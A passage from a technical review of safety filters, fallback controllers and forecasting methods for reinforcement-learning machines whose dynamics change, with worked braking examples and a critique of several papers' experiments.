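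Articles 15 and 43 apply directly to some regulated products, including medical devices and lifts. They do not apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains, which have their own safety laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, including industrial robots, into this second group. It requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Article 15, but the list of articles to carry over does not include Article 43, so its exception for planned learning does not automatically extend to industrial robots.

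In aviation, the Commission must take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Separately, EASA (2026) released broader draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026. Guidance on reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight, because a developer can finish training before certification and freeze the policy.

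## Filtering actions and falling back to a safe controller

A safety filter checks each action just before the machine carries it out, so it can protect a machine whose policy is outdated or still being learned. But the check relies on a model of the machine, and a change in conditions can make both the model and the policy wrong at the same time.

### Checking each action

At every time step, the policy proposes an action and the filter predicts the resulting state. If the machine could still stay safe from that state, the action goes to the actuators unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it, usually with the closest action that passes the check. If no action passes, a fallback controller takes over. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works, so engineers can use the same filter with a neural network or a simple formula.

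The filter has to keep the machine inside a set of collision-free states where it always has an action that keeps it in the set. Checking only that the next state is free of collisions isn't enough. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second has not hit anything, but no action can prevent a crash.

Control barrier functions are a standard way to do this. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents them as the counterpart for safety of the Lyapunov functions that engineers use to prove stability. Let *h*(*x*) measure how far the state *x* is from danger, with *h* ≥ 0 meaning safe. The function *h* is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one available action *u* for which

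$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

where α is a positive constant in the simplest case. The machine may approach danger, but ever more slowly, and at *h* = 0 it may not go any closer.

For a car at speed *v*, at a distance *D* from a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is the distance left over after braking. If the strongest possible braking is *a* = μ*g*, then

$$h=D-\frac{v^2}{2a},\qquad\text{and the condition becomes}\qquad u\le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

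where *u* is the car's acceleration. At 20 metres per second on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and α at 1 per second, the filter allows the following:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | 30.9 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 50 m | 20.9 m | 0.3 m/s² |
| 40 m | 10.9 m | −3.1 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0.9 m | −6.6 m/s² |

If the policy proposes to brake at 2 metres per second squared when the obstacle is 40 metres away, the filter raises this to 3.1. When the spare distance reaches zero, the car has to brake as hard as it can, which is just enough to stop in time.

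If friction drops to 0.3 and the filter still assumes 0.7, these limits are badly wrong. The car needs 68 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the obstacle, the filter would still let it accelerate, although it could no longer stop in time. At 40 metres, the filter would require braking at 3.1 metres per second squared, but the tyres can supply only 2.9.

### A margin for unknown parameters

Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, combined a barrier function with the kind of parameter estimate that adaptive controllers use. For a single unknown parameter θ with estimate θ̂, their proof follows the quantity

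$$H=h-\frac{(\hat\theta-\theta)^2}{2\gamma}$$

where γ is the adaptation gain. As in the Lyapunov proof for the warehouse cart, the update law cancels the term that contains the unknown error. If *H* starts at zero or above and never falls, *h* cannot become negative. The machine therefore has to start far enough from danger, with *h* at least *c*²/2γ, where *c* is the largest possible initial error.

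Nobody can calculate *H* without knowing θ, so Taylor and Ames required that *h* itself never fall. Taken literally, this would stop a car from ever getting closer to the one ahead. In a car-following simulation, they softened the requirement by making *h* constant except near the safety limit, a gap in metres of 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. Replacing their requirement with the ordinary barrier condition does not guarantee safety, because in one of their examples the machine then leaves the safe set.

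Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, found a less restrictive condition. They replaced the unknown error with the largest error ϑ that the estimate could have:

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha\left(h-\frac{\vartheta^2}{2\gamma}\right)$$

The machine may now approach danger until *h* has fallen to ϑ²/2γ. Suppose the cart has a speed limit of 1.2 metres per second and its drag could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, so that ϑ is 1. With γ = 1, the margin is 0.5 metres per second and the cart has to stay below 0.7. Raising γ to 10 would cut the margin to 0.05, but fast adaptation carries other risks, such as the oscillations described earlier. Lopez and colleagues prefer to reduce ϑ instead. Each measurement rules out the parameter values that could not have produced it, allowing for noise. If the measurements narrow the drag to between 1.4 and 1.6, ϑ falls to 0.2 and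 the margin to 0.02, so the cart may travel at up to 1.18 metres per second.

They simulated an aircraft that had to fly half a loop without pitching faster than 50 degrees per second. Two aerodynamic parameters were unknown. With their gain of 20, the formula gives a margin of about 24 degrees per second at the start and 0.3 once measurements had narrowed the ranges of both parameters. The aircraft's pitch rate peaked at 97.9% of the limit. A controller based on Taylor and Ames's softened requirement also stayed safe, but it used less of the permitted range and its commands oscillated rapidly.

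The proof assumes that the true parameters are constant, and the range of possible values can only shrink. The margin is therefore smallest after a long period of steady operation, which leaves little room for conditions to change. Suppose the cart is moving at 1.18 metres per second on carpet when it reaches the smooth floor, where drag is only 0.5. The motor force that kept its speed constant now accelerates it at about 1.2 metres per second squared, and it exceeds the speed limit within two hundredths of a second. New measurements soon rule out every value between 1.4 and 1.6. The empty range is a useful alarm, but it comes after the cart has exceeded the limit.

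With the original range and a speed below 0.7, the cart would have stayed within the limit. That range already included the new value, so the proof can restart at the moment of the change. A designer can protect the machine against a sudden change by keeping the range wide enough to include every value that could occur next, but the machine must then drive slowly all the time.

### Adaptive shielding

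Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, present a filter for machines that have no simple formula with a few unknown numbers. It predicts the next state with a function encoder, a weighted sum of learned functions much like Neural-Fly's:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=b_1g_1(s_t,a_t)+b_2g_2(s_t,a_t)+\dots+b_kg_k(s_t,a_t)$$

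During operation, only the weights *b* change, and ordinary least squares estimates them from recent transitions. For example, suppose a cart's acceleration is *b*₁ times the motor command minus *b*₂ times the speed. If a command of 2 gives an acceleration of 1 at standstill and 0.7 at a speed of 1, then *b*₁ is 0.5 and *b*₂ is 0.3. The learned functions are more complicated, but the weights are calculated in the same way. The policy also receives the weights, so it can adapt without retraining.

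At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is further from every hazard than a set distance (0.275 in the experiments), the policy acts without further checks.
2. Otherwise the policy draws several candidate actions at random from its distribution.
3. The function encoder predicts the next state for each candidate.
4. The shield takes the predicted clearance, meaning the distance to the nearest hazard beyond the required minimum, and subtracts 2Γ, where Γ is a bound on the prediction error. The factor of 2 allows for errors in both the robot's position and the hazard's.
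5. The robot takes one of the highest-scoring candidates with a positive score. If no candidate has a positive score, it takes the best one anyway.

For example, when Γ is 0.03, candidates with predicted clearances of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 score 0.04, 0.01 and −0.01, and the shield drops the third.

The bound Γ comes from conformal prediction, which Agia also used to set an alarm threshold. With *t* past errors and a permitted miss rate δ, the bound is the *k*th smallest error, where *k* is (*t* + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. For 100 errors and a δ of 2%, this is the 99th smallest. The next error exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 2%, provided it is no more likely to be large than the earlier ones. A distribution shift breaks this guarantee, and dependence between a robot's successive states can also break it. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which adjusts the bound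 as new errors arrive to keep the long-run miss rate near δ.

They trained two simulated robots on four navigation tasks. At the start of each episode, they multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used more obstacles and factors from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5. The robots triggered the full check at 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. Running time per episode rose by 5% to 45%, or at most 1.8 seconds.

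In the test environments, the complete method had few violations and high reward, even though the competing methods received the true parameters. But the complete method also penalizes actions with a high expected cost during training, and it is unclear how much the shield contributes. In one training task, PPO-Lagrangian violated the safety condition at 13.4% of steps. The rate fell to 2.2% with the penalty alone and to 2.4% with both the penalty and the shield, using ten candidate actions. When Kwon and colleagues added both to another algorithm, RCPO, again with ten candidates, the violation rate fell in four of the eight combinations of robot and task and rose in the other four. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

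The shield also predicts only one or two steps ahead, because errors accumulate over longer predictions. That may be enough for a small robot that can stop almost at once. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and making 20 decisions a second covers one metre per step but needs 29 metres to stop. The shield would react far too late unless its clearance measure included the stopping distance.

### What a 2% error rate allows

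Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where ε̄ is the average probability that no action passes the check. If some action always passes, the bound is δ, or 2% in their experiments. If none passes at 5% of steps, it rises to 6.9%.

Like other limits on an average, this one allows violations to come in bursts. A rate of 2% over 10,000 steps allows 200 violations. If conditions change four times, there could be 50 violations in a row after each change, which at 20 decisions a second is 2.5 seconds of continuous violation. Such bursts are likely because the prediction error jumps when the dynamics change, while Γ still reflects the smaller earlier errors.

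The experiments do not test this case, since the parameters stayed fixed within each episode. The nearest equivalent is the start of an episode, when the robot first encounters new parameters. But the method applies no conformal margin for the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects prediction errors. For a robot making 20 decisions a second, that is five seconds without the margin, when the weights *b* are least certain. A designer could start with a wide margin and narrow it as the errors come in, as Lopez and colleagues do with their parameter ranges.

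### A model car with unseen loads

Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, tested a filter of this general kind on a real car at one-tenth scale. Their method, SafeDPA, has four phases. It first learns a policy and a model of the dynamics in simulation, both of which depend on a short description of the conditions. It then trains a network to infer that description from recent states and actions. In the third phase a small amount of real driving corrects the model, and in the fourth the car drives with a barrier-function filter:

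$$h(\hat x_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_t)+\epsilon$$

The hat marks a prediction, η sets how quickly the car may approach danger, and ε covers errors in the model and in the inferred conditions. Suppose *h* is the clearance in metres, η is 0.2 and ε is 0.05. If the clearance is 0.5 metres, the predicted next clearance must be at least 0.45 metres. If the clearance is below ε/η, or 0.25 metres, the car must move away from the obstacle. Doubling ε would double this distance.

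For the third phase, Xiao and colleagues drove the car in circles on open ground and collected a thousandth as much data as in simulation, equivalent to about 17 minutes of driving. This made the model nearly ten times as accurate. The car then had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, sometimes dragging a box or a chair that it had never encountered. They compared SafeDPA with a version that skipped the real driving data and with an adaptive policy that had learned from a collision penalty but had no filter:

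| Share of runs without a collision | Car alone | Dragging a box | Dragging a chair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDPA | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| SafeDPA without real data | 34% | 70% | 45% |
| Collision penalty, no filter | 25% | 50% | 25% |

These are large improvements on real equipment, and the comparison suggests that much of the benefit came from correcting the model. But the car on its own still collided in a quarter of its runs. The safety proof requires ε to exceed the worst error in every state, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that exact error bounds are hard to find. The load was attached from the start, so the experiments did not test how the car handles one that appears or falls off at speed.

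### A cooling system for electric vehicles

A plant that runs at a steady operating point can explore more slowly than a car. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, tuned the thermal management system of a battery electric vehicle. An ordinary feedback controller kept the system at its setpoints, and the learner adjusted those setpoints to save energy. Their method doesn't predict whether a proposed setpoint is safe. It uses a barrier function to limit how far the setpoint may move:

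$$\Delta a\propto\frac{1}{B},\qquad B=-\frac1\zeta\,\ln\frac{\gamma h}{1+\gamma h}$$

Here *h* is the distance to the safety limit, and γ and ζ are constants. If the limit is a temperature and both constants are 1, a step taken 1 degree below the limit is 15% as large as one taken 9 degrees below it, and a step taken a tenth of a degree below is 4% as large. The method uses a Gaussian process, the statistical model that SafeOpt also uses, to pick the direction that should reveal the most about efficiency.

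In simulation, the method stayed within the safety limit and came within 1.25% of the best setting. It needed 28% less experiment time than random exploration and 18% less than a method that only explored uncertain settings. On a vehicle test bench, it came within 2% of the highest possible efficiency.

Garg and colleagues needed a safe starting setpoint and a measurement of the quantity at risk, but no prior model of the system. Small steps give the learner time to detect that the system is gradually approaching a limit. They offer less protection if the weather warms up between steps, because the system can cross its limit without the learner moving the setpoint.

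### Switching to a trusted controller

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which replaces the whole controller instead of correcting single actions. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains the switching rule using the recoverable region, the states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. A decision module switches to the simple controller if the next action would take the machine out of this region.

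Their example is a small simulated rover that brakes at up to 1.6 metres per second squared. The simple controller brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and moves off slowly enough to remain recoverable. With 0.2 metres of required clearance and 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors, a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2\times1.6}+0.2+0.01\ \text{metres}$$

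away. At the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, that is 0.41 metres.

In the original Simplex design, the simple controller stays active until a person re-enables the other controller. Neural Simplex switches back automatically, which on the rover happens once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between this distance and the one that triggers the fallback prevents rapid switching between controllers.

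The method also retrains the neural network while the simple controller drives. At every step the network proposes an action, which the rover doesn't carry out, and a simulation predicts the result. The network learns from this prediction, with a large penalty if the action would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. Over 10,000 runs, the rover switched controllers 456 times, and the network trained for about 71,000 steps, or two hours of driving. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. It tried to leave the recoverable region in 8 runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Three million more steps of the original training improved the network less.

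Penalizing unsafe proposals matters because a policy that learns behind a filter may otherwise never learn that they are dangerous. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum. When run without the filter, policies that had learned only from the safe actions that replaced their unsafe ones chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while policies that had been penalized for the unsafe proposals did so in none. A designer who plans to remove a filter after training, or whose filter might fail, should therefore record the actions the policy proposed as well as those the machine took.

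Neural Simplex suits a policy with gaps in its training better than a machine whose dynamics have changed. Both the recoverable region and the simulated results come from a model of the machine, so if the floor becomes slippery, the network still trains on a simulated dry floor. Phan and colleagues assume the model is correct and leave deviations between it and the machine to future work.

### When no action passes

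A filter can find no admissible action either because the machine can no longer be kept safe or because the safety condition doesn't suit the situation. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road, 40 metres from a stationary obstacle. Taylor and Ames's rule for following a moving car requires a gap of 1.8 times the speed, so *h* is 4 metres. With α at 1 per second, the barrier condition requires braking at 8.9 metres per second squared, but the brakes can supply only 6.9. The filter therefore finds no admissible action, although the car can stop 11 metres short of the obstacle. The earlier choice of *h*, which includes the braking distance, avoids this failure.

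Control limits can also change during operation. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) adapts the barrier condition to these changes, with adaptive cruise control as its test case. This can keep the condition solvable in more situations, but it cannot restore braking force that the tyres have lost.

If a violation is unavoidable, the machine must still act. On the slippery road, full braking from 40 metres removes nearly 60% of the impact energy. Kwon and colleagues' shield picks the action with the largest predicted clearance at the next step, which may not be the least harmful action because the rule ignores impact speed.

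### When the fallback is out of date

Engineers verify a fallback under particular conditions, and the change that makes the policy fail may weaken the fallback too. If the floor becomes so slippery that the rover can brake only half as hard, its stopping distance at top speed doubles to 0.4 metres. The decision module still switches at 0.41 metres, so the rover stops one centimetre from the obstacle instead of 21. If the rover can brake only a third as hard as it originally could, it hits the obstacle at about 0.45 metres per second, even though the decision module switches at the intended distance.

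One remedy is to calculate the recoverable region for the worst conditions the machine could meet. To stay safe with a third of its braking, the rover would have to switch to the fallback at 0.81 metres when at top speed, or keep its original switching distance and never exceed 0.46 metres per second. Another remedy is to widen the margin before a forecast change. Both decisions have to be made before the emergency, because the fallback needs enough room to work.

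A fallback that rarely runs can also develop hidden faults, as the unused actuator did in Nguyen and Huynh's experiments. Regularly testing the emergency brakes under safe conditions would reveal such faults and give the filter a recent measurement of braking strength.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many fallbacks stop the machine, but stopping isn't always safe. A drone that cuts its motors, for example, falls. In another of Phan and colleagues' simulations, a neural network controlled an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The fallback switches off the insulin pump but can't remove insulin already in the body, so the decision module has to switch to it before an overdose, while blood sugar may still look normal. Of the first 400 runs, 250 needed the fallback. After retraining, none of the remaining 9,600 did.

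The recoverable region in this simulation protects only against low blood sugar. If the pump stayed off for too long, blood sugar could rise above the safe range of 4 to 11 millimoles per litre, and the rule would still count the patient's state as recoverable. A fallback that prevents one hazard can cause another, so its verification has to cover how long it may run as well as when it should start.

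The danger of stopping a car depends on where it stops. A stalled robotaxi on a city street may only block traffic, but if a car stops in its lane on the slippery, foggy road, the next car may not detect it in time to avoid it. Pulling off the road is safer, but it requires working steering, a view of the roadside and enough grip to get there. Each requirement makes the fallback more complicated and may no longer be met after the change that triggered it.

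## Forecasting change and comparing it with the speed of adaptation

A fallback needs enough distance to work, and a car that detects ice only after driving onto it may not have enough left, but an earlier warning can provide it. Slowing from 20 to 15 metres per second at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes 2.5 seconds and about 44 metres. If the warning comes 100 metres before the ice, the car can slow to 15 metres per second before reaching it. At that speed, it can stop within the 40 metres of visible road, even with a friction coefficient of 0.3.

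*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) distinguishes this proactive adaptation from reactive adaptation, which starts only after a change. LILAC, an early proactive method presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020), learns how the hidden context tends to change from one episode to the next.

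*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compares how fast conditions change with how often the learner updates its policy. In its example, a robot has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box. If it acts every second, it gets ten observations and can predict the box's position well, but has time for only one policy update between attempts. If it acts every three seconds, it can make three updates between attempts, but has only four observations to predict from. Lee and colleagues aimed to increase reward, whereas Tomashevskiy's later papers use a similar comparison to set safety limits.

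### Demand and capacity

Tomashevskiy's adjustment-speed method uses an encoder, similar in purpose to Han and Feng's, to turn recent transitions into a list of numbers κ that describes the context. A second network forecasts κ ten updates ahead. The adaptation demand *A* is the distance between this forecast and the current estimate of κ.

The adaptation capacity *C* comes from training runs. Tomashevskiy takes the shifts after which the average violation rate over the next 1,000 steps stayed at or below a tolerated rate η, and sets *C* to a chosen quantile *q* of their sizes:

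$$A_t=\lVert\hat\kappa_{t+10}-\hat\kappa_t\rVert,\qquad C=\text{Quantile}_q\{A_t:\bar v_t\le\eta\},\qquad \rho_t=\frac{A_t}{C}$$

If the ratio ρ is above 1, the forecast shift is larger than those the system can be expected to recover from. A safety filter then lowers the highest predicted cost that it accepts, from τ₀ to

$$\tau_t=\tau_0-\lambda\max(0,\rho_t-1)$$

Suppose traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers describe the context. They are now 0.2 and 0.3, and the forecast is 0.8 and 1.1, so the demand is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. In training, the system recovered from ten shifts, of sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With *q* at 0.9, the capacity is the ninth smallest of these, 0.8, and the ratio of demand to capacity is 1.25. If τ₀ is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.4. The policy now proposes to hold the car's speed, and the filter predicts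 a cost of 0.45 from the gaps to other cars and the time to a collision. The original threshold would allow this, but the cost exceeds the tightened one, so the filter picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, such as slowing down.

The demand does not depend on the direction of the forecast change. A forecast that heavy traffic will clear gives the same demand as a forecast that light traffic will thicken, so the car may become more cautious as the road empties.

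The capacity rule also leaves out failures. If the system in the example experienced 20 shifts between 0.7 and 0.9 in size and recovered from only three, its capacity would still be 0.8. A safer rule would use the share of recoveries at each size. Capacity can also fall over time because, as Tomashevskiy acknowledges, neural networks may lose some of their ability to learn during long training.

A more serious weakness is that the extra caution ends when the change arrives. Once the traffic in the example has thickened, the estimate and the forecast are both close to 0.8 and 1.1, so the demand is near zero. The threshold then returns to 0.5, although the policy has had only about ten steps to adapt. It helps that the filter by then calculates costs for the new context, but a designer who wants protection throughout the adjustment period would have to keep the threshold tight until the violation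 rate or the residuals settle.

### LILAC+ and its three constraints

LILAC+, which Tomashevskiy presented two months before the adjustment-speed method, makes each action satisfy three constraints:

- The *context-based constraint* adjusts concrete limits, such as the gap to the car ahead and the time to a collision, to the current and forecast traffic.
- The *adaptation-speed constraint* tightens those limits when the ratio of demand to capacity exceeds 1. Capacity here is the largest recent shift after which the filter again found acceptable actions without using its fallback. It therefore measures how well the filter copes, and one lucky recovery can raise it.
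- The *budget constraint* spreads the remaining allowance of safety cost over the remaining steps.

If *B* is the remaining budget and *N* the number of steps left, the highest cost allowed at the next step is

$$\tau=\frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R+\beta\max(0,\rho-1)}$$

where *R* is the predicted risk and α and β are weights. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, the basic allowance is 0.1. If the risk term adds 1 and the adaptation term adds 0.5, it shrinks to 0.04. This works for costs that vary in size. If every violation costs exactly 1, any threshold below 1 forbids all predicted violations, and the adjustments make no difference.

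Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ in a driving simulation, described in the Farama Foundation's *Merge*, in which the learning car is already on the highway and has to keep up its speed while making room for vehicles joining from a ramp. Traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise changed during the test. The averages cover 30 runs:

| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
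| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.5 | 2,024 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.7 | 1,913 |

Fixed constraints account for 98% of the total reduction in violations. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the remaining violations, but its reward was 8% lower than with fixed constraints and 38% lower than with no constraints. Part of its advantage could come from being stricter on average, so a fair comparison would tighten the fixed constraints until they gave the same reward as LILAC+. However, the car kept less clearance with LILAC+ than with fixed constraints, so it was not simply staying further from other traffic.

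Tomashevskiy reports an average of 1.55 violations with a standard deviation of 0.01. Whole-number counts with that average must have a standard deviation of about 0.5 or more, so each run's figure is probably already an average over many episodes.

Because the detector read the traffic conditions from the simulator, the experiment left out the detection delay and most errors in diagnosis.

The forecaster is also poorly suited to its purpose, because it predicts the most likely sequence of contexts and has a built-in bias toward no change. If every context has a 60% chance of lasting to the next step, the most likely sequence is always no change, so the demand is zero and the adaptation-speed constraint never tightens. Yet the chance of at least one change within ten steps is over 99%.

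### How much of the gain comes from forecasting

A third method, from Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, comes with a test that separates forecasting from the other components. Here conditions change only between episodes. The method infers the context at the start of each episode, forecasts the contexts of later ones, and uses conformal prediction to put a margin for error around each forecast. The filter accepts only actions that should keep the car clear of other vehicles for every context within that margin. In the same merging task, with a 30% chance of a change after each episode, the results were:

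| Method | Collision rate | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety method | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint for the current context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast without a margin for error | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Forecast with a margin for error | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Adding a forecast lowered the collision rate by only 0.7 percentage points. Adding the margin lowered it by another 1.8, but that reduction may have little to do with predicting change. The filter's formula pairs the car's position several *steps* ahead with the context forecast for the same number of *episodes* ahead, although the context cannot change before the current episode ends. In effect, the filter is more cautious because it requires the car to be safe in a range of conditions that it will not meet in this episode. This would reduce collisions even if the forecasts were poor. The full method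 also cut collisions from 5.6% to 0.2% for a DQN learner whose conditions never changed, where there was nothing to forecast.

The unprotected learners' results are better evidence that change itself is dangerous. When the chance of conditions changing after each episode increased from 5% to 50%, DQN's collision rate rose from 9.3% to 19.1% and PPO's from 5.7% to 16.6%. Each rate comes from three training runs, and Tomashevskiy does not report how soon after a change the collisions happened.

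### The adjustment-speed experiment

The experiment in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint* was meant to measure exactly that. Tomashevskiy trained DQN learners for 20,000 steps in the merging task, ten runs per method. At every step, the traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing. One version used the ratio of demand to capacity only to adjust the reward, by subtracting a penalty for risky actions when the ratio exceeded 1. Another used it only to tighten the filter, and the full method did both. The table gives the share of steps with a violation and the 95% confidence range:

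| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after | Worst 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected | 6.90% ± 0.69 | 6.98% ± 0.54 | 8.40% ± 0.39 |
| Adjusted reward only | 5.60% ± 2.18 | 5.98% ± 0.54 | 4.15% ± 2.67 |
| Filter only | 5.10% ± 1.18 | 3.08% ± 0.64 | 3.35% ± 1.67 |
| Full method | 4.40% ± 1.03 | 4.02% ± 0.31 | 5.35% ± 0.98 |

The full method clearly had fewer violations than the unprotected learner. Tomashevskiy emphasises that it had the lowest early violation rate, but the difference from the filter alone is well within the uncertainty. In the later window the filter alone did better, so adjusting the reward as well may have made the results worse.

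These results don't show what happens after a change, because switches occur every second step on average, and the first 1,000 steps after one switch contain about 500 more. The early windows overlap so much that their average is close to the violation rate of the whole run, while the later windows leave out the first 3,000 steps of training. The filter-only learner's drop from 5.1% to 3.1% therefore probably reflects progress in training. The unprotected learner's early and late rates could hardly have differed in this design.

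The time scale is also odd for driving. At the simulator's default of one decision per second, traffic conditions change every two seconds and an early window lasts 17 minutes. In the Farama Foundation's code, an episode ends when the car crashes or passes the 370-metre mark, which it reaches in less than 20 seconds at normal speeds. Each early window therefore covers more than 50 separate drives.

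Forecasting is nearly impossible under these conditions. If the context updates at every step, the chance of ten steps passing without a switch is only 0.1%, and the current traffic is almost useless for predicting the traffic ten steps later. A network trained to minimise forecast error would mostly predict the average context. The demand would then measure how unusual the current conditions are, and the system would become cautious in unusual traffic whether or not a change was coming. The capacity has a similar problem, because the 1,000 steps after a large shift contain much the same mixture of conditions as those after a small one.

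Two of the rows also contradict the definitions. The last column gives the worst rate among a set of 1,000-step windows that includes every early window, so the early rate should never exceed it. The early rate is higher for the adjusted reward and for the filter alone, so at least one column must come from a different calculation than the one Tomashevskiy describes.

Tomashevskiy also plotted the violation rate against the time since the last switch, which is the right measure for this question. But the ten runs together contain only about 200 steps that came ten or more steps after a switch. At the unprotected learner's rate, those steps would include around 14 violations, too few to show a trend. In further tests with rarer switches, the full method still had fewer early violations than the unprotected learner. But even at the lowest rate, a switch came every 100 steps on average, so each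 early window contained about ten switches.

The experiment doesn't include a fixed-threshold filter for comparison, so it can't show that the ratio improves on ordinary filtering. It also doesn't report reward, and a car that drove very cautiously might have scored just as well.

### A bound on violations after a shift

Tomashevskiy also gives a bound on the probability of a violation after a context shift of size δ:

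$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\alpha+L\,\delta$$

Here α is the probability of a violation under the old conditions, to which the policy has adapted, and *L* measures how sensitive safety is to the context. The proof assumes the dynamics and the safety cost are Lipschitz continuous in the context, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of the shift. If α is 0.5%, *L* is 0.1 and the shift is 0.5, the probability of a violation is at most 5.5%.

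The inequality gives only an upper bound, so it does not show that larger shifts cause more violations. It also includes neither the speed of adaptation nor the capacity *C*. The smoothness assumption can fail to give a useful limit where safety changes abruptly. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 40 metres away can just stop in time if the friction coefficient is 0.52, but not if it is 0.50. The bound then holds only if *L* is at least 50, which puts it above 100% for any shift larger than 0.02.

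Tomashevskiy's guarantee for the third method weakens quickly with time. The chance of losing the safe clearance within *n* steps is at most α + *nq*, where α here is the chance that the true context lies outside the forecast's margin and *q* is the chance that a clearance prediction is too optimistic. If α is 1% and *q* is 0.1%, the limit is 2% for ten steps. An hour of driving at one decision per second contains 360 ten-step blocks, and their limits add up to 720%.

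### Changes with and without warning signs

Forecasting is most useful when something measurable precedes the change. A weather service can warn of ice, and traffic thickens at about the same time every weekday. The forecast need not be very accurate if unnecessary caution does little harm. In the earlier example, a car that reached a slippery stretch without warning had a 1 in 220 chance of a collision before it had slowed down. Suppose that 30% of ice warnings are correct and that each one makes the car drive a kilometre at 15 metres per second instead of 20, adding 17 seconds to the trip. About 730 warnings then prevent one collision and cause roughly three and a half hours of delay in total.

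Wear can also be predicted, but a ten-step forecast would miss it. The brakes in the earlier example wear so slowly that the change over ten steps is practically zero, and so is the demand. A straight line fitted to ten weeks of brake tests would show when the car will no longer be able to stop in time, early enough to replace the pads or lower the top speed. This forecast needs a known physical limit and a horizon of weeks, and it does not use the learner's capacity to adapt.

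Some changes, such as a tyre puncture or a load slipping from a gripper, happen without warning. Before such a change, the forecaster predicts that conditions will stay the same, so the filter keeps its normal threshold. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that LILAC+ may set the wrong constraints when a change is abrupt or unlike any in the forecaster's data.

Forecasting can make a system less safe if it leads designers to relax the normal limits. Suppose an unexpected change causes 2 violations under strict limits and 30 under looser ones, and forecasting prevents all violations from 90% of changes. Looser limits with forecasting then average 3 violations per change, compared with 2 for strict limits without forecasting and 0.2 for strict limits with it.

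### A test with isolated changes

An experimenter could test whether violations concentrate after a change by training a learner until its violation rate is steady, then starting pairs of runs from a saved copy. Both runs in a pair would begin with the same traffic. In only one of them, conditions would change at a random moment and then stay the same for longer than the slowest method needs to recover. The difference in violations between the two runs at each step would be the effect of the change. Coursey and colleagues came closest to this design by spacing changes widely, but their learners did not have to detect the changes.

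The test would usually need only about 30 pairs of runs to detect a doubling of the violation rate from 7% to 14% in the first ten steps after a change, if violations were independent from step to step. Because violations tend to come in bursts, a few hundred pairs would be safer. With 5,000 steps per run, 300 pairs take 3 million steps, which is feasible in a simulator.

The changes should vary in size, so that the experimenter can check whether learners recover more often from shifts below the calculated capacity than from larger ones. Half of the changes could follow a warning sign, such as falling temperature before ice, and the rest could come without one. The detector should use only the car's own sensors. For comparison, the test needs a fixed filter tuned to earn the same reward, and a filter that adapts to the current context without forecasting.

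## Driverless cars in public service

Robotaxis encounter changed conditions on public roads, where the changes are not spaced out as they would be in a test. There is no public evidence that robotaxis explore by reinforcement learning in traffic. A car has seconds to detect and interpret an unfamiliar situation with the software it already has. Adaptation takes weeks because it requires a software release for the whole fleet.

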